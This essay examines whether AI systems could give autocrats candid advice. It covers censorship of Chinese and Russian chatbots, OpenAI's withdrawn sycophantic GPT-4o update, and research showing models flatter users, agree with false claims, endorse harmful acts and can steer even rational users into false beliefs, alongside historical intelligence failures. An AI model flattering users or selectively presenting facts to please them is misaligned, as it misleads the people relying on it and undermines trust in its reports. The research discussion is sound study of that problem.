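If the judges flag 10% of a model's answers, the corrected figure is 20%. The correction almost triples any small error in the flagged share. GigaChat's corrected score was 79%, for example, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 52% to 100%.

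The findings about the system prompt are better supported and matter more here. Like other users, a ruler probably won't read a chatbot's system prompt. If an aide can use that prompt to make a model encourage the public to obey, the aide can presumably use it to make the model tell the ruler that his plans are going well.

### What is known about Russian models

Russian practice is less well documented than Chinese practice. The Insider's *AI in an iron grip* reports that YandexGPT and GigaChat are tightly censored and that their developers trained them only on datasets the state had approved. The article, from a publication hostile to the Kremlin, gives no source for this. The claim about training data is hard to believe, since a capable model needs an enormous amount of text and the state would have had to approve all of it.

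Russian companies would have reason to censor their models even without detailed rules for AI. Since March 2022, Russian law has punished people for spreading what the authorities consider false information about the armed forces, and no company would want to be the first prosecuted for what its chatbot says. In the questionnaires that Einwiller and colleagues used, however, GigaChat had the highest score for authoritarian answers and YandexGPT the lowest, so any pressure on the two companies did not give their models the same general attitudes. The benchmark did not measure what the models say about the war in Ukraine.

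### A separate model for the ruler

All these studies tested models that the public can use. Rulers who censor their citizens often keep better information for themselves. Saddam Hussein, for example, watched Western satellite news. A government could similarly have one model for its citizens and a franker one for its leaders.

Chinese law appears to leave room for this. Under Article 2, the Measures apply to services offered to the public and exempt companies, research institutes and other bodies that develop or use AI without offering it to the public. The article does not name state organs, but a model that only the leadership could use would not be offered to the public, so the rules on core socialist values would probably not apply to it. Other laws and Party discipline would still bind the people who built it.

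How much work a franker model would take depends on where the control lies.

| Point of control | What the ruler's staff would have to do | What could still mislead him |
|---|---|---|
| Output filter | Run the model without the filter | Everything the model learned in training |
| System prompt | Write a new one | The wishes of whoever writes it |
| Fine-tuning | Obtain the model's parameters and train it on candid answers | The judgement of whoever chooses those answers |
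| Training data | Find the missing text and retrain the model, or supply documents with each question | Errors in the documents |

A state can do much of this easily and could make a domestic developer help. The last row is the hardest because repression stops people from writing some criticism down, so no archive contains it.

Censorship meant for citizens can also affect officials by accident, as Iraq's ban on hostile websites did under Saddam. A ministry in Beijing that buys an ordinary commercial model may have the same problem. Its staff could ask for the filter to be switched off, but the model would keep the habits it learned in fine-tuning, and the ministry may not realise how many answers those habits affect.

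### China's internal reference reports

China has long produced separate news reports for officials. Journalists at Xinhua, the state news agency, and other state media write *internal reference reports* on subjects that they may not cover publicly, such as corruption, accidents and unrest. The state restricts who may read them, and the most sensitive go only to senior leaders. An autocracy can therefore authorise people to record unwelcome facts while keeping those facts from the public.

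Outsiders can only partly judge how reliable the reports are. Researchers can read many issues from the 1950s and early 1960s, but current ones are secret. Historians of the Great Leap Forward have quoted accounts of hunger from the older issues, so some of the truth reached Beijing during the famine. But the journalists depended on the Party running the campaign, and after the purge of critics in 1957 they had good reason to be careful. The surviving issues also don't show which stories the journalists decided not to write.

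A report about a corrupt county official helps the leadership control its subordinates, and the official it threatens is far from the leaders who read it. But a report that the leader's own policy is failing puts the person who wrote it at risk. An AI system with access to internal reports would therefore probably have better information about local officials than about decisions made at the top, such as going to war.

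### Who would ask for candour

An official would have to commission the more candid model, and the request itself could be dangerous. He can safely ask for "a more capable analytical tool", but to get a candid one he has to specify that it should be able to conclude that the leader is wrong. To test it, the developers would need to ask it whether the leader's main policies have failed, read the answers, and mark a well-argued "yes" as a success. The records of those tests would be hard to explain if the official who protected the developers lost his position.

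The risk may not be prohibitive, because Chinese companies already handle forbidden material under state orders. The standard obliges them to collect hundreds of questions that a model should refuse and thousands of forbidden keywords. With a written order, an engineer could probably work on the same subjects to make a model answer instead of refuse. But while companies have a clear external test for what a model must not say to the public, no regulator has published one for what it should tell the ruler, so engineers would have to guess how much candour he really wants, and guessing cautiously is safer for them. Only the ruler could convincingly tell them, and he would have to want answers he might not like.

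Open-weight models reduce the need for permission. A small team can download one, run it on its own computers without the developer's filter, and write its own system prompt. The team does not have to reveal its questions to the developer. A team in Beijing or Moscow could use an American model this way, or compare models from several countries to expose some of the omissions in each.

A downloaded model keeps what it learned in training. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, two small open-weight models, one American and one Chinese, refused 37% of the requests about China and 22% of those set elsewhere. Fine-tuning can change such habits. Waight and colleagues used it to make Llama 2 more favourable to the Chinese government, and someone with different texts could presumably push a model the other way. But an aide could also use it to make the leader's private model praise the leader.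 A ruler who can't inspect the model's parameters or instructions has to trust the people who maintain them, just as he has to trust the people who write his briefings. Even an honest team may end up with a model that flatters its users, because chat models can learn to flatter from users' reactions.

### What is documented about leaders' use

No reliable public account shows what Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin has asked a language model, or whether either has used one for advice. It is also unclear whether AI analysis from a foreign ministry or general staff has influenced either leader's decisions. A contract or press release can show that an office bought a system, but not whether the system gave candid answers or whether anyone passed them on.

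Official announcements mostly concern policing. In July 2026 Alexander Bastrykin, the head of Russia's Investigative Committee, said his agency was using AI to search video footage and identify suspects. The Insider lists similar uses in China, Iran, Turkey and Belarus.

The Insider describes one project that came closer to political analysis. The FSB's Second Service, which deals with political opposition and terrorism, hired a company in Kazan called Mikord to build a system named Pauk ("spider"). Pauk was meant to collect Russian and foreign news, combine it with the FSB's own material on a closed network, identify activists and forecast protests.

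If the system had worked, it might have warned the leadership about public anger without relying on an officer's willingness to report it. It could also have reflected the FSB's assumptions, since the service would have chosen what counted as a threat. According to The Insider, Mikord had won large state contracts through its connections with former senior officials, but could not build a stable system that worked across both networks. The FSB suspended the project. Its duty officers still monitor the news with their older software and write the daily summaries for the leadership themselves.

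## Chat models that learned to please their users

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, four days after starting to release it, because the updated model flattered users. OpenAI had made several changes to the model's training that each looked like an improvement, but together they seem to have made it too agreeable. No government had demanded this, whereas China's requires chatbots to give acceptable answers about politics.

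### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the episode, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI first fine-tunes a model on examples of good answers and then uses *reinforcement learning*. The model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Some signals measure whether an answer is correct or safe, and others measure whether users like it. OpenAI decides how much weight each signal gets.

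The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small shift in weights can be enough to make training favour flattery, even though nobody chose to reward it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the main signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, while users' feedback scores the flattering one 2 points higher. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and users' feedback has 20%, the candid answer wins by 0.4 points. If the main signal's weight falls to 60%, the flattering answer wins by 0.2.

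OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations, and the company did not work out how much each change contributed.

OpenAI's tests before the release had looked good. The automatic ones covered areas such as mathematics, coding and general chat, but none specifically tracked sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' reaction, and later called this the wrong decision. Users' approval had also helped to train the model, so a test based on it was unlikely to reveal that they were approving of the wrong thing.

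Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, copied on its forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The company promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when users reacted well.

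### How approval can teach agreement

Sharma, Tong and colleagues had described the danger two years earlier in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In one test, they asked for comments on famous poems but named the wrong poet, using only poems that the assistant could attribute correctly when asked. The assistants frequently repeated the mistake, in one case discussing a poem by John Donne as Sylvia Plath's. In another test, the user answered a reply with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3, an early Anthropic model, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

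Developers usually train a chat model on human approval in three steps. First, paid workers read pairs of answers and choose the better one in each pair. The developer then trains a second system, called a *preference model*, to predict those choices, because the final step needs far more scores than people could supply. In that step, the developer uses reinforcement learning to train the chat model to write answers that the preference model scores highly. If the workers slightly favor answers that agree with the user, the preference model can learn that bias along with their better reasons for choosing.

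The last step can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. Suppose that workers choose an agreeable answer over an equally well-written candid one 55% of the time. A chat model that copied the workers would agree 55% of the time, but training for the highest score pushes it towards the agreeable answer every time. Developers usually limit this with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. If the penalty has strength β and training runs to its mathematical optimum, the odds of an agreeable answer become

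starting odds × (55/45)^(1/β).

From even odds, a penalty of 0.1 produces agreement 88% of the time, and a penalty of 0.05 produces it 98% of the time.

Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 of the workers' choices from an Anthropic dataset. They labelled the answers for 23 features, such as being truthful or assertive. Workers rewarded truthfulness, but matching the user's beliefs was also consistently among the features that best predicted which answer they chose, though no single feature changed the probability by more than about 6%.

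The preference model behind Claude 2 was less reliable. Sharma and colleagues tested it on common misconceptions, each with a reply that agreed with the user and a reply that corrected them. It scored the agreeing reply above a brief correction 95% of the time. This overstates the problem, because the researchers had picked each agreeing reply for its persuasiveness from 4,096 attempts, while the brief corrections gave no explanation. When the correction explained the mistake, it usually scored higher, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply scored higher 45% of the time.

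Approval is probably not the only cause of sycophancy, since Claude 2 already showed some before reinforcement learning began. Further training increased some forms of it but not others.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) further weaken the simple version of the story in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta. They argue that agreement is a fault only when the user is wrong or the claim needs qualifying. They examined three datasets of human choices between answers, including the one Sharma and colleagues used (HH-RLHF), and measured how much more often people chose the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one.

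| Users' claims | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 points | +8.6 points | +1.5 points |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or personal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Most of the gaps are small, and part of the preference is harmless, because people reasonably like a model to agree when they are right. A model could still learn from such data that agreement earns a reward whether or not the user is right. The one large gap comes from Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote for the answer they prefer. The paid annotators of Community Alignment, recruited in five countries for a study of differences in values, slightly preferred answers that resisted invalid claims. How much the data rewards flattery therefore depends a good deal on whom the developer asks and what it asks them to judge.

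Many developers now let another AI system do some of the judging, but this can also encourage flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a Claude model to write grading instructions for desirable qualities such as supportiveness and social harmony. The request did not mention flattery, but the instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small Llama model under 20 such sets of instructions, and under 20 opposite sets. On average, it agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time under the original instructions and 36.9% under the opposite ones, and the gap was still growing when training stopped. The researchers had picked the 20 qualities because they expected them to encourage flattery, and randomly chosen qualities had mixed effects. The experiment therefore shows that grading for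 desirable qualities can encourage flattery, but not how often it does.

### Whether the problem has shrunk

Testing whether a model agrees with false statements misses much of its flattery, because many questions have no agreed answer. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often models endorse what a user has done or plans to do. Across 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, the AI endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

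One of their tests used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose posts whose writers the forum had judged to be at fault. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases. They also endorsed 47% of statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. These percentages leave out answers that took no clear position. Reddit voters are not an authority on right and wrong, but a model that sides with half of the people they judged to be at fault is giving those people little independent judgement.

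Cheng and colleagues then ran experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with either a flattering or a more critical chatbot. Those who talked to the flattering one rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to make amends. They also trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. In a separate experiment with written scenarios, flattery had a stronger effect on people who considered the adviser objective. A ruler who turns to a machine because he thinks it has no interests of its own may therefore be more easily swayed by its flattery.

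An exploratory analysis in the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues suggests how the flattery worked: the flattering chatbot was less likely to mention the other person in the quarrel or consider his point of view. If this carries over to foreign policy, a flattering analyst would be weakest on what the enemy thinks and intends, which Saddam Hussein and Stalin both misjudged.

The models in that study are from the GPT-4o generation. The best recent comparison is by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who tested 14 models, including Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They wrote 3,298 messages to draw out unwarranted agreement and used an AI judge that matched human verdicts about 92% of the time. The rate of unwarranted agreement ranged from 0.18% for the best model to 47.88% for the worst, and several Claude models were close to zero.

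This measure counts failures to challenge a doubtful claim, so a low rate does not prove that a model is accurate. A model that disputed everything would score perfectly, but a ruler would learn as little from it as from one that never objected.

Developers' own results are harder to use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 calls it the company's most aligned model so far on an automated behavioural audit, but this is an overall judgement, and the card's summary gives no separate result for sycophancy. The summary does report a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of, a fault that can mislead a ruler even without flattery.

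The evidence suggests that some developers have nearly eliminated one form of the problem, in which a model agrees with a mistaken claim in a single message. Other models in the same comparison still did this often. Cheng and colleagues' figures on models endorsing users' conduct predate the 2026 models, so they can't show whether such endorsement has declined.

### When the user states a view first

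A ruler's analysts usually know what he thinks before they begin, and in several experiments models were also told the user's view before answering. Sharma and colleagues asked models factual questions with and without a hint from the user, such as "I think the answer is [wrong answer] but I'm really not sure". Even this weak hint reduced accuracy by up to 27%. Llama 2 was affected most and GPT-4 least. Sharma and colleagues also describe earlier tests by Ethan Perez and others, in which users introduced themselves as holding a certain view on politics or philosophy and the models' answers leaned towards it.

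Newer models are less prone to telling users what they want to hear, but they still do it. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of the user before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by 7 percentage points on average. It rose in all 14 models, by only 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus but by 21.4 in the older GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference, so the models were apparently responding to the match between the profile and the message. A long earlier conversation about personal matters also increased inappropriate agreement, while one about mathematics and science slightly reduced it.

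The user's attitude mattered more than the profile. Without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 14% of messages from users who seemed open to disagreement and 34% of messages from users who seemed closed to it. The profile's effect was no smaller when the stakes were higher. A ruler who writes the way Saddam spoke to his generals would probably get worse answers than a curious one, even from a model he cannot punish.

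None of these experiments was designed to test models with a head of state, a commander or a military assessment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote some of their messages to apply pressure through social authority, but the messages often mixed several kinds of pressure. Two AI judges agreed that the intended kind was dominant in only 23% of a sample, so the results can't isolate the effect of rank. The claim that a president would get more flattery than a student is therefore an inference. It is reasonable because models respond to much weaker cues, but a developer could also train a model to be more careful when an official asks about war.

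### How a rational user can be led astray

Someone who reasons perfectly can still end up confident of something false after talking to a flattering chatbot. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this with simulated conversations in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. They wanted to explain why some people came to hold outlandish beliefs after weeks of talking to a chatbot, but their model fits any question with two possible answers. Suppose the user wants to know whether a neighbouring army will fight. It will, but she starts out undecided.

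In each round she voices one of the two opinions, with a probability equal to her current belief in it. The chatbot then looks at two facts, each with a 60% chance of supporting the true opinion and a 40% chance of supporting the false one. An impartial reply reports one of these facts at random. A sycophantic reply supports the opinion she just voiced, with an invented fact if necessary. The *sycophancy rate* is the share of replies that are sycophantic.

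The user assumes that every reply is impartial and revises her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Each reply therefore multiplies the odds of the claim it supports by 1.5 (60% divided by 40%). Once she has heard 12 more facts for the falsehood than for the truth, she is over 99% sure of the falsehood.

The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each sycophancy rate. With an impartial chatbot, users hardly ever became 99% sure of the falsehood. This was significantly more common at a sycophancy rate of only 10%, and at 100% it happened to half of the users. A chatbot that made up facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion, did less damage.

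Forbidding the chatbot to invent anything helped but did not solve the problem, and the reason follows from the model's numbers. A chatbot that always flatters but uses only true facts picks one that supports the opinion the user voices, if it can. If she voices the false opinion, it can do so unless both facts point to the truth, so she hears a misleading fact 64% of the time. If she voices the true opinion, she hears one only when both facts are misleading, which happens 16% of the time. While she is undecided, these average out to 40%, the same as with an impartial chatbot. But if she happens to hear a few misleading facts and becomes more than about 71% sure of the falsehood, she voices it so often that most of what she hears supports it. From then on, true statements tend to push her further from the truth, because she assumes each one was chosen impartially.

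The sycophancy rate determines how easily this can happen. By the same arithmetic, if fewer than about 42% of replies are sycophantic, the facts move her towards the truth on average, however wrong she is, and misleading her takes a longer run of bad luck. At 60%, the tipping point comes when she is about 85% sure. As a rough guide to real chatbots, Chandra and colleagues cite a 2025 study that put the rate at 50% to 70%.

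They also simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may be flattering her and keeps estimating how often it does. She became falsely confident much less often. Flattery rates between 10% and 50% still put her at more risk than an impartial chatbot would, but from 60% upwards the risk declined, because she noticed the flattery and stopped relying on the answers. A chatbot that flattered her using only true facts misled her more often than one that made facts up, probably because selective truth is harder to detect.

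Knowing about sycophancy therefore helps more than the paper's title suggests. If this user's assumptions about the chatbot are correct, she can become 99% sure of the falsehood in only about 1% of conversations, averaged over all the rates of sycophancy she considers possible. If it happened more often, her 99% confidence would be too high. Real people do less well. Chandra and colleagues mention two men, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, who came to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy but kept spiralling.

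The simulated user also has no other source of information, whereas an ordinary person can ask a friend or read a newspaper. A ruler has even more sources, but if his ministers and intelligence services all know his opinion, checking the chatbot against them may give him the same selection of facts.

### Courtiers and chat models

Chandra and colleagues compare sycophantic chatbots to the yes-men Prendergast described. A chat model fears nothing, but approval shapes its answers much as it shapes a ruler's court. The ruler's promotions gradually fill the court with people who are good at pleasing him, and training, in much less time, makes the kinds of answers that won approval more likely. In both cases the result can look like dishonesty even though nobody decided to deceive anyone.

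The poem experiment resembles a reporting failure. The assistants could name the right poet when asked directly, but left the name out when the user had named a different poet. Saddam's air force officers likewise replaced an accurate report after he rebuked Hamdani.

The comparison fails in three ways that favour the machine. One is that researchers can put a model through the same situation a thousand times, changing the user's opinion each time, to see whether its conclusions change. Nobody could have done this with Golikov and Stalin in the spring of 1941. In 2025 Anthropic used one of its own models to hold thousands of simulated conversations with OpenAI's models, and reported some concern about sycophancy or misuse in all of those models except o3. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, so its findings deserve some caution, but others can repeat this kind of test.

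Staff can also ask a model a question without revealing who is asking or what he hopes to hear. They can ask it twice, once as if the ruler favoured an attack and once as if he opposed it, and compare the answers. This is harder to do with an official who remembers what the ruler said at last week's meeting. But a loaded question can still skew the model's answer, and a model with access to the news may guess whose office is interested.

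The third difference is that developers can retrain a model or restore an earlier version. OpenAI replaced the flattering GPT-4o with the previous version in about a day. Stalin could not have done the same with Golikov. He could have brought back Proskurov, but only by admitting that he had been wrong to dismiss him.

All three advantages depend on somebody recognising flattery. Testers have the right answer to compare with for a poem or a trivia question, but before a war nobody can be certain whether the enemy's army will fight. Testers can still use past wars, provided the outcomes are not in the training data, or check whether a model's answer changes when only the user's stated opinion does. The second test can detect a model that changes its answer to suit the ruler, but not one that gives everyone the same wrong answer.

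## What the cases share, where they differ, and what an AI analyst could have changed

In all four historical cases, the ruler held a firm opinion about the enemy before the decisive reports reached his capital. The cases differ in where accurate information was lost.

| Case | What people below knew | Main point of failure | What the ruler already believed | Independent source | Strength of the evidence |
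|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalin, 1941 | Germany was preparing to attack, though predicted dates varied | Stalin rejected reports he had read; Golikov's slant helped him do it | Hitler would deal with Britain first, and Britain was spreading war rumours | Yes: the security service reported to him directly | Good: published documents, some memoirs |
| KGB nuclear alert, early 1980s | Officers in London saw no attack coming | Moscow asked only for signs of an attack | America might strike if it became strong enough | Western newspapers, which officers searched only for signs of war | Good for London, poor for the Politburo |
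| Saddam, 1990–2003 | The army was in poor condition; some advisers expected America to fight | Officers hid the army's condition; Saddam rejected warnings about America | Iraq had won in 1991, and Americans would not accept heavy casualties | Yes: foreign news and Tariq Aziz | Good: captured files and tapes, self-serving interviews |
| Putin, 2022 | Surveys found distrust of politicians but strong trust in the army | Probably the question, possibly also the reporting | Ukrainians and Russians were one people | Yes: foreign news and published analysis | Fair for the surveys, weak for what Putin read |

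The only clear example of subordinates knowing the truth while the ruler did not comes from Iraq, and it concerns only the state of the army. Stalin read accurate warnings, and Saddam listened to Aziz.

The KGB's alert also differs from the other cases in that the Soviet leaders of the early 1980s overrated a danger, while Stalin, Saddam and Putin underrated one. Officers pleased the Soviet leaders by sending bad news. The courtier problem pushes reports towards what the ruler believes, whether that is reassuring or alarming. An adviser who was habitually gloomier than everyone else would have helped Saddam somewhat but made Andropov's fears worse.

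### Four counterfactuals

We can imagine an AI system of roughly today's ability in each capital. It has access to the government's own reports and the foreign press, it has no information about what happened next, and nobody has trained it to agree with the ruler. This has to remain a thought experiment, because existing models were trained on accounts of how these wars ended.

Iraq's army is the case best suited to such a system. Working vehicles burn fuel and need spare parts, so a program could have checked reports of working vehicles against fuel records and repair orders. Saddam's precautions against a coup might even have helped, because officers who could not talk to one another could not coordinate their lies. The system would probably have shown that the army was in much worse condition than its commanders claimed.

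Getting this to Saddam would have been harder. Qusay, who gave orders not to tell his father about the seventy broken vehicles, would presumably have withheld an AI's report too. If it had reached Saddam, he might have acted on it, because he could accept bad news about equipment and kept his air force out of the war. But learning the truth about his tanks would not have let him stop the 2003 war, because Washington started it. At best, he would have planned a better defence or taken the advisers who wanted full disclosure more seriously.

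Saddam did have a choice about invading Kuwait in August 1990, but an honest AI analyst could easily have misjudged how the United States would respond. The United States had no defence treaty with Kuwait, and about a week before the invasion its ambassador, April Glaspie, told Saddam that Washington took no position on Arab border disputes. An AI analyst weighing this evidence might have concluded that the Americans would stay out. By late October, with American troops arriving in Saudi Arabia, it would probably have reached Aziz's conclusion that they meant to fight, but Saddam had already dismissed that argument when Aziz made it.

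In 2022 the system could have read the FSB's surveys, Ukrainian newspapers and commercial satellite images. According to RUSI, Russia's failures included preparing poorly for Ukraine's mud season and not foreseeing determined resistance or a united Western response. The mud would have been easy to predict from weather records, which officials have little reason to falsify. The Western response was harder to predict because it depended partly on how long Ukraine held out.

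Whether the system would have warned about resistance depends on what the FSB asked it. If someone had asked whether an occupation would hold, it could have warned that the surveys were a poor guide to how people would behave under attack. But the FSB's Ukraine directorate mostly wanted to know whom it could use in occupied towns. For that, the system would have produced longer and better lists of collaborators. RUSI's account suggests this use is more likely, because the Russian services' first job is to protect the regime by pursuing its enemies, and strategic intelligence is a by-product.

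The system would probably have made the same mistake about the battle for Kyiv as American intelligence did, unless it had honest data on Russian units. Its report would also have had to pass through the Fifth Service, whose network the system might have judged nearly worthless. We can only guess what Putin would have done with the report, though he had reportedly ignored experts who disagreed with him.

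During the KGB's alert, the system could have read every station's fortnightly reports, including the empty ones, and years of British newspapers. It would have found that blood drives and lit office windows are common in peacetime, and that the current fortnight was not unusual. But if headquarters had only given it the list of indicators and told it to look for matches, it would have found more in a day than the London station found in a month.

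A report that nothing stood out might have done some good. Andropov had doubts of his own, and the Soviet leaders calmed down once no attack came, so evidence could influence them. But counting lit windows could not have shown what America might do later if it became much stronger, which was what they feared most.

In 1941 the system could have read Fitin's reports alongside Golikov's, the border guards' sightings and the trade figures. It could have traced several failed predictions to one postponed plan instead of counting them as separate errors. It would probably have judged an attack that summer more likely than not, but been quite unsure of the day. Its report could have reached Stalin, as Fitin's did. But Stalin thought that foreign governments were planting the warnings, and he could have dismissed the system's report for the same reason, since it would repeat any planted reports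 it had read.

Greater accuracy would have helped little, as some made-up numbers illustrate. Say Stalin put the chance of an attack at 30%, and the system warned of 90% of real attacks but also raised a false alarm in 10% of the other cases. If he trusted it, a warning would have raised his estimate to 79%. If he thought there was an 80% chance that an enemy had rigged it to warn of an attack whether or not one was coming, his estimate would have risen only to 34%. Under the same suspicion, a warning from a system that never made an honest mistake would have raised it to 35%.

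A more useful report might have compared the harm of losing the aircraft on the ground with the harm of dispersing them, without disputing the forecast. If losing them would be 50 times as bad, dispersal is worth doing whenever the risk of that loss is above 2%. Stalin could have ordered it while still believing that the warnings were British lies.

Another channel of information can therefore help most when subordinates hide something that records still show. It can help much less when the ruler has asked the wrong question, unless it is allowed to flag the mistake, and least when he has already decided that its sources are corrupt.

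### Honest answers that are wrong

An unwelcome answer can still be wrong, though a ruler who finally gets one may take its unpleasantness as a sign of accuracy. The scores from VRYAN, the KGB's computer model, were unwelcome, but they rested on an untested premise.

It is also hard to learn to judge wars accurately. *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, a review of how psychological biases affect nuclear decisions, explains why by comparison with weather forecasters, who predict rain well because they make many forecasts and soon find out whether they were right. They do worse with hurricanes and tornadoes, which are rarer. Rulers face decisions about war even less often.

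Suppose a ruler asks an AI system about ten possible wars over his career, and somehow learns the right answer each time. A system that is right 70% of the time will still get six or fewer right in about 35% of such careers, and one that tosses a coin will get seven or more right in about 17%. The ruler might therefore never find out which kind of system he had.

The same review argues that AI systems built on human input often magnify human biases. It recommends that decision-makers consider other explanations for what they see and ask explicitly why they might be wrong. An AI system could at least write down the case against their view when asked, which a courtier may be too frightened to do.

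### Personalist rulers and lost wars

Writers chose these four cases because they went wrong, so the cases can't show how often feared rulers misjudge wars. Feared rulers are also sometimes well informed. Stalin, for example, already knew about the American atomic bomb project from his spies when President Truman hinted at it in July 1945.

The political scientist Jessica Weeks compared dictatorships more systematically in her book *Dictators at War and Peace*. She sorted them by whether other members of the regime could remove the leader, and by whether those in charge were civilians or soldiers. One of her measures is the militarised dispute, which includes threats and displays of force as well as fighting. The table below shows her results, which Reiter, Downes and colleagues (2016) discuss in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 7*.

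| Type of regime | Starting disputes, compared with democracies | Winning wars, compared with democracies | Leader's fate after a defeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian leader whom other civilians can remove | No more likely | As likely to win | Often loses office |
| Military junta | Significantly more likely | No significant difference | Loses office about as often as the civilian above |
| Leader whom nobody can remove | Significantly more likely | Significantly more likely to lose | Far more likely to stay in power |

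"Significantly" means that chance is unlikely to explain a difference, which may be large or small. Weeks's earlier article, *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), similarly finds that civilian regimes with powerful elites are no more belligerent overall than democracies, so autocracy alone is a poor predictor of reckless war.

The courtier problem could explain this pattern, but so could other things. A ruler who expects to survive a defeat can reasonably accept worse odds, even with perfect information. Suppose, for illustration, that victory is worth 100 points to a ruler and peace is worth 0. If he would lose office and 100 points in a defeat, he should attack only when his chance of winning is above 50%. If he would keep office and lose only 30 points, he should attack whenever his chance is above 23%. If the wars each ruler could start are spread evenly across all chances of winning, the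 first ruler will lose 25% of the wars he starts and the second 38%, although neither was misinformed.

A second explanation is that personalist rulers have weaker armies. In his contribution to the roundtable, Downes notes that precautions against coups, like Saddam's, make an army fight badly. They should also make the ruler more cautious, but often they don't, which suggests that he doesn't know how weak his army has become.

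Personality may matter as well. *Strongmen and Straw Men* argues that personalist regimes tend to select leaders whose characteristics make them more likely to use force. *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* adds that men who gained power by trusting their instincts have reason to keep trusting them. Better reports would do little to change which leaders these regimes select or how much those leaders trust their instincts.

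The roundtable reviewers also doubt whether the categories are complete. Alex Weisiger notes that the Persian Gulf monarchies do not fit them easily and that communist ideology might account for some of the results. Downes points to imperial Japan, Germany under the Kaiser and Egypt in 1967 as civilian-led governments that faced a powerful army. Weeks's case studies include Stalin and Saddam, so her account of them can't count as separate support for what this comparison already says about them.

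### How information reaches leaders

Weeks's data show who starts wars and who loses them, which is only indirect evidence of what leaders knew. In *The Institutional Origins of Miscalculation in China's International Crises*, the political scientist Tyler Jost looks at how information moves inside the state. In *integrated* institutions, diplomats, soldiers and intelligence officers can all inform the leader and see and challenge one another's information. In *siloed* institutions, they report to the leader but not to one another. *Fragmented* institutions keep them away from the leader's decisions.

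Jost later tested the theory on 152 countries from 1946 to 2015 in his book *Bureaucracies at War*. His main measure was whether a state started an international crisis and then failed to achieve its core objectives. By his count, states failed in more than half of the crises they started after the Second World War, and states with integrated institutions were significantly less likely to start crises that failed. In *Uncertainty and Miscalculation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, a review of the book, Mastro (2025) considers the book's biggest statistical contribution to be the finding that institutional design predicts crisis decision-making better than regime type does.

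China under Mao is the most useful comparison because the ruler stayed the same. In 1962 Beijing feared an invasion by the Nationalists on Taiwan. Mao's institutions were still integrated, and Jost credits them with helping to avoid a miscalculation. A Chinese diplomat raised the matter with the American ambassador in Warsaw, who told him that Washington would not support an attack, and the crisis passed. By 1969 Mao distrusted his officials and had fragmented those institutions. He expected that ambushing Soviet troops on the border would make Moscow back off, but it led to a war scare. Some Chinese diplomats had privately doubted that the Soviet threat was as severe as he thought.

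The comparison is imperfect because China was responding to a threat in 1962 but started the conflict in 1969, and by then the Cultural Revolution had changed much more than who attended meetings. But it shows that a ruler as dangerous to contradict as Mao could at one time get useful information from his own officials.

Democracies have also misjudged conflicts. Jost blames fragmented institutions for India's misjudgement of China before their 1962 war, when Prime Minister Nehru marginalised his defence advisers. He gives much the same explanation for President Lyndon Johnson's decision to escalate the war in Vietnam in 1965, although American war games had forecast that escalation would not make North Vietnam give up. In Pakistan, soldiers could report to Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif without other departments checking what they told him, and in 1999 he approved the Kargil operation against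 India on that basis.

A leader may knowingly keep bad institutions. According to Jost, well-informed officials who can share information with each other are also better able to oppose him, so leaders who fear their bureaucracy accept worse information. Such leaders may also differ from others in ways that themselves cause failures, so it is hard to say how much of the statistical difference in failures comes from the institutions. Failure in a crisis also doesn't prove that a leader miscalculated, because he may have knowingly accepted poor odds.

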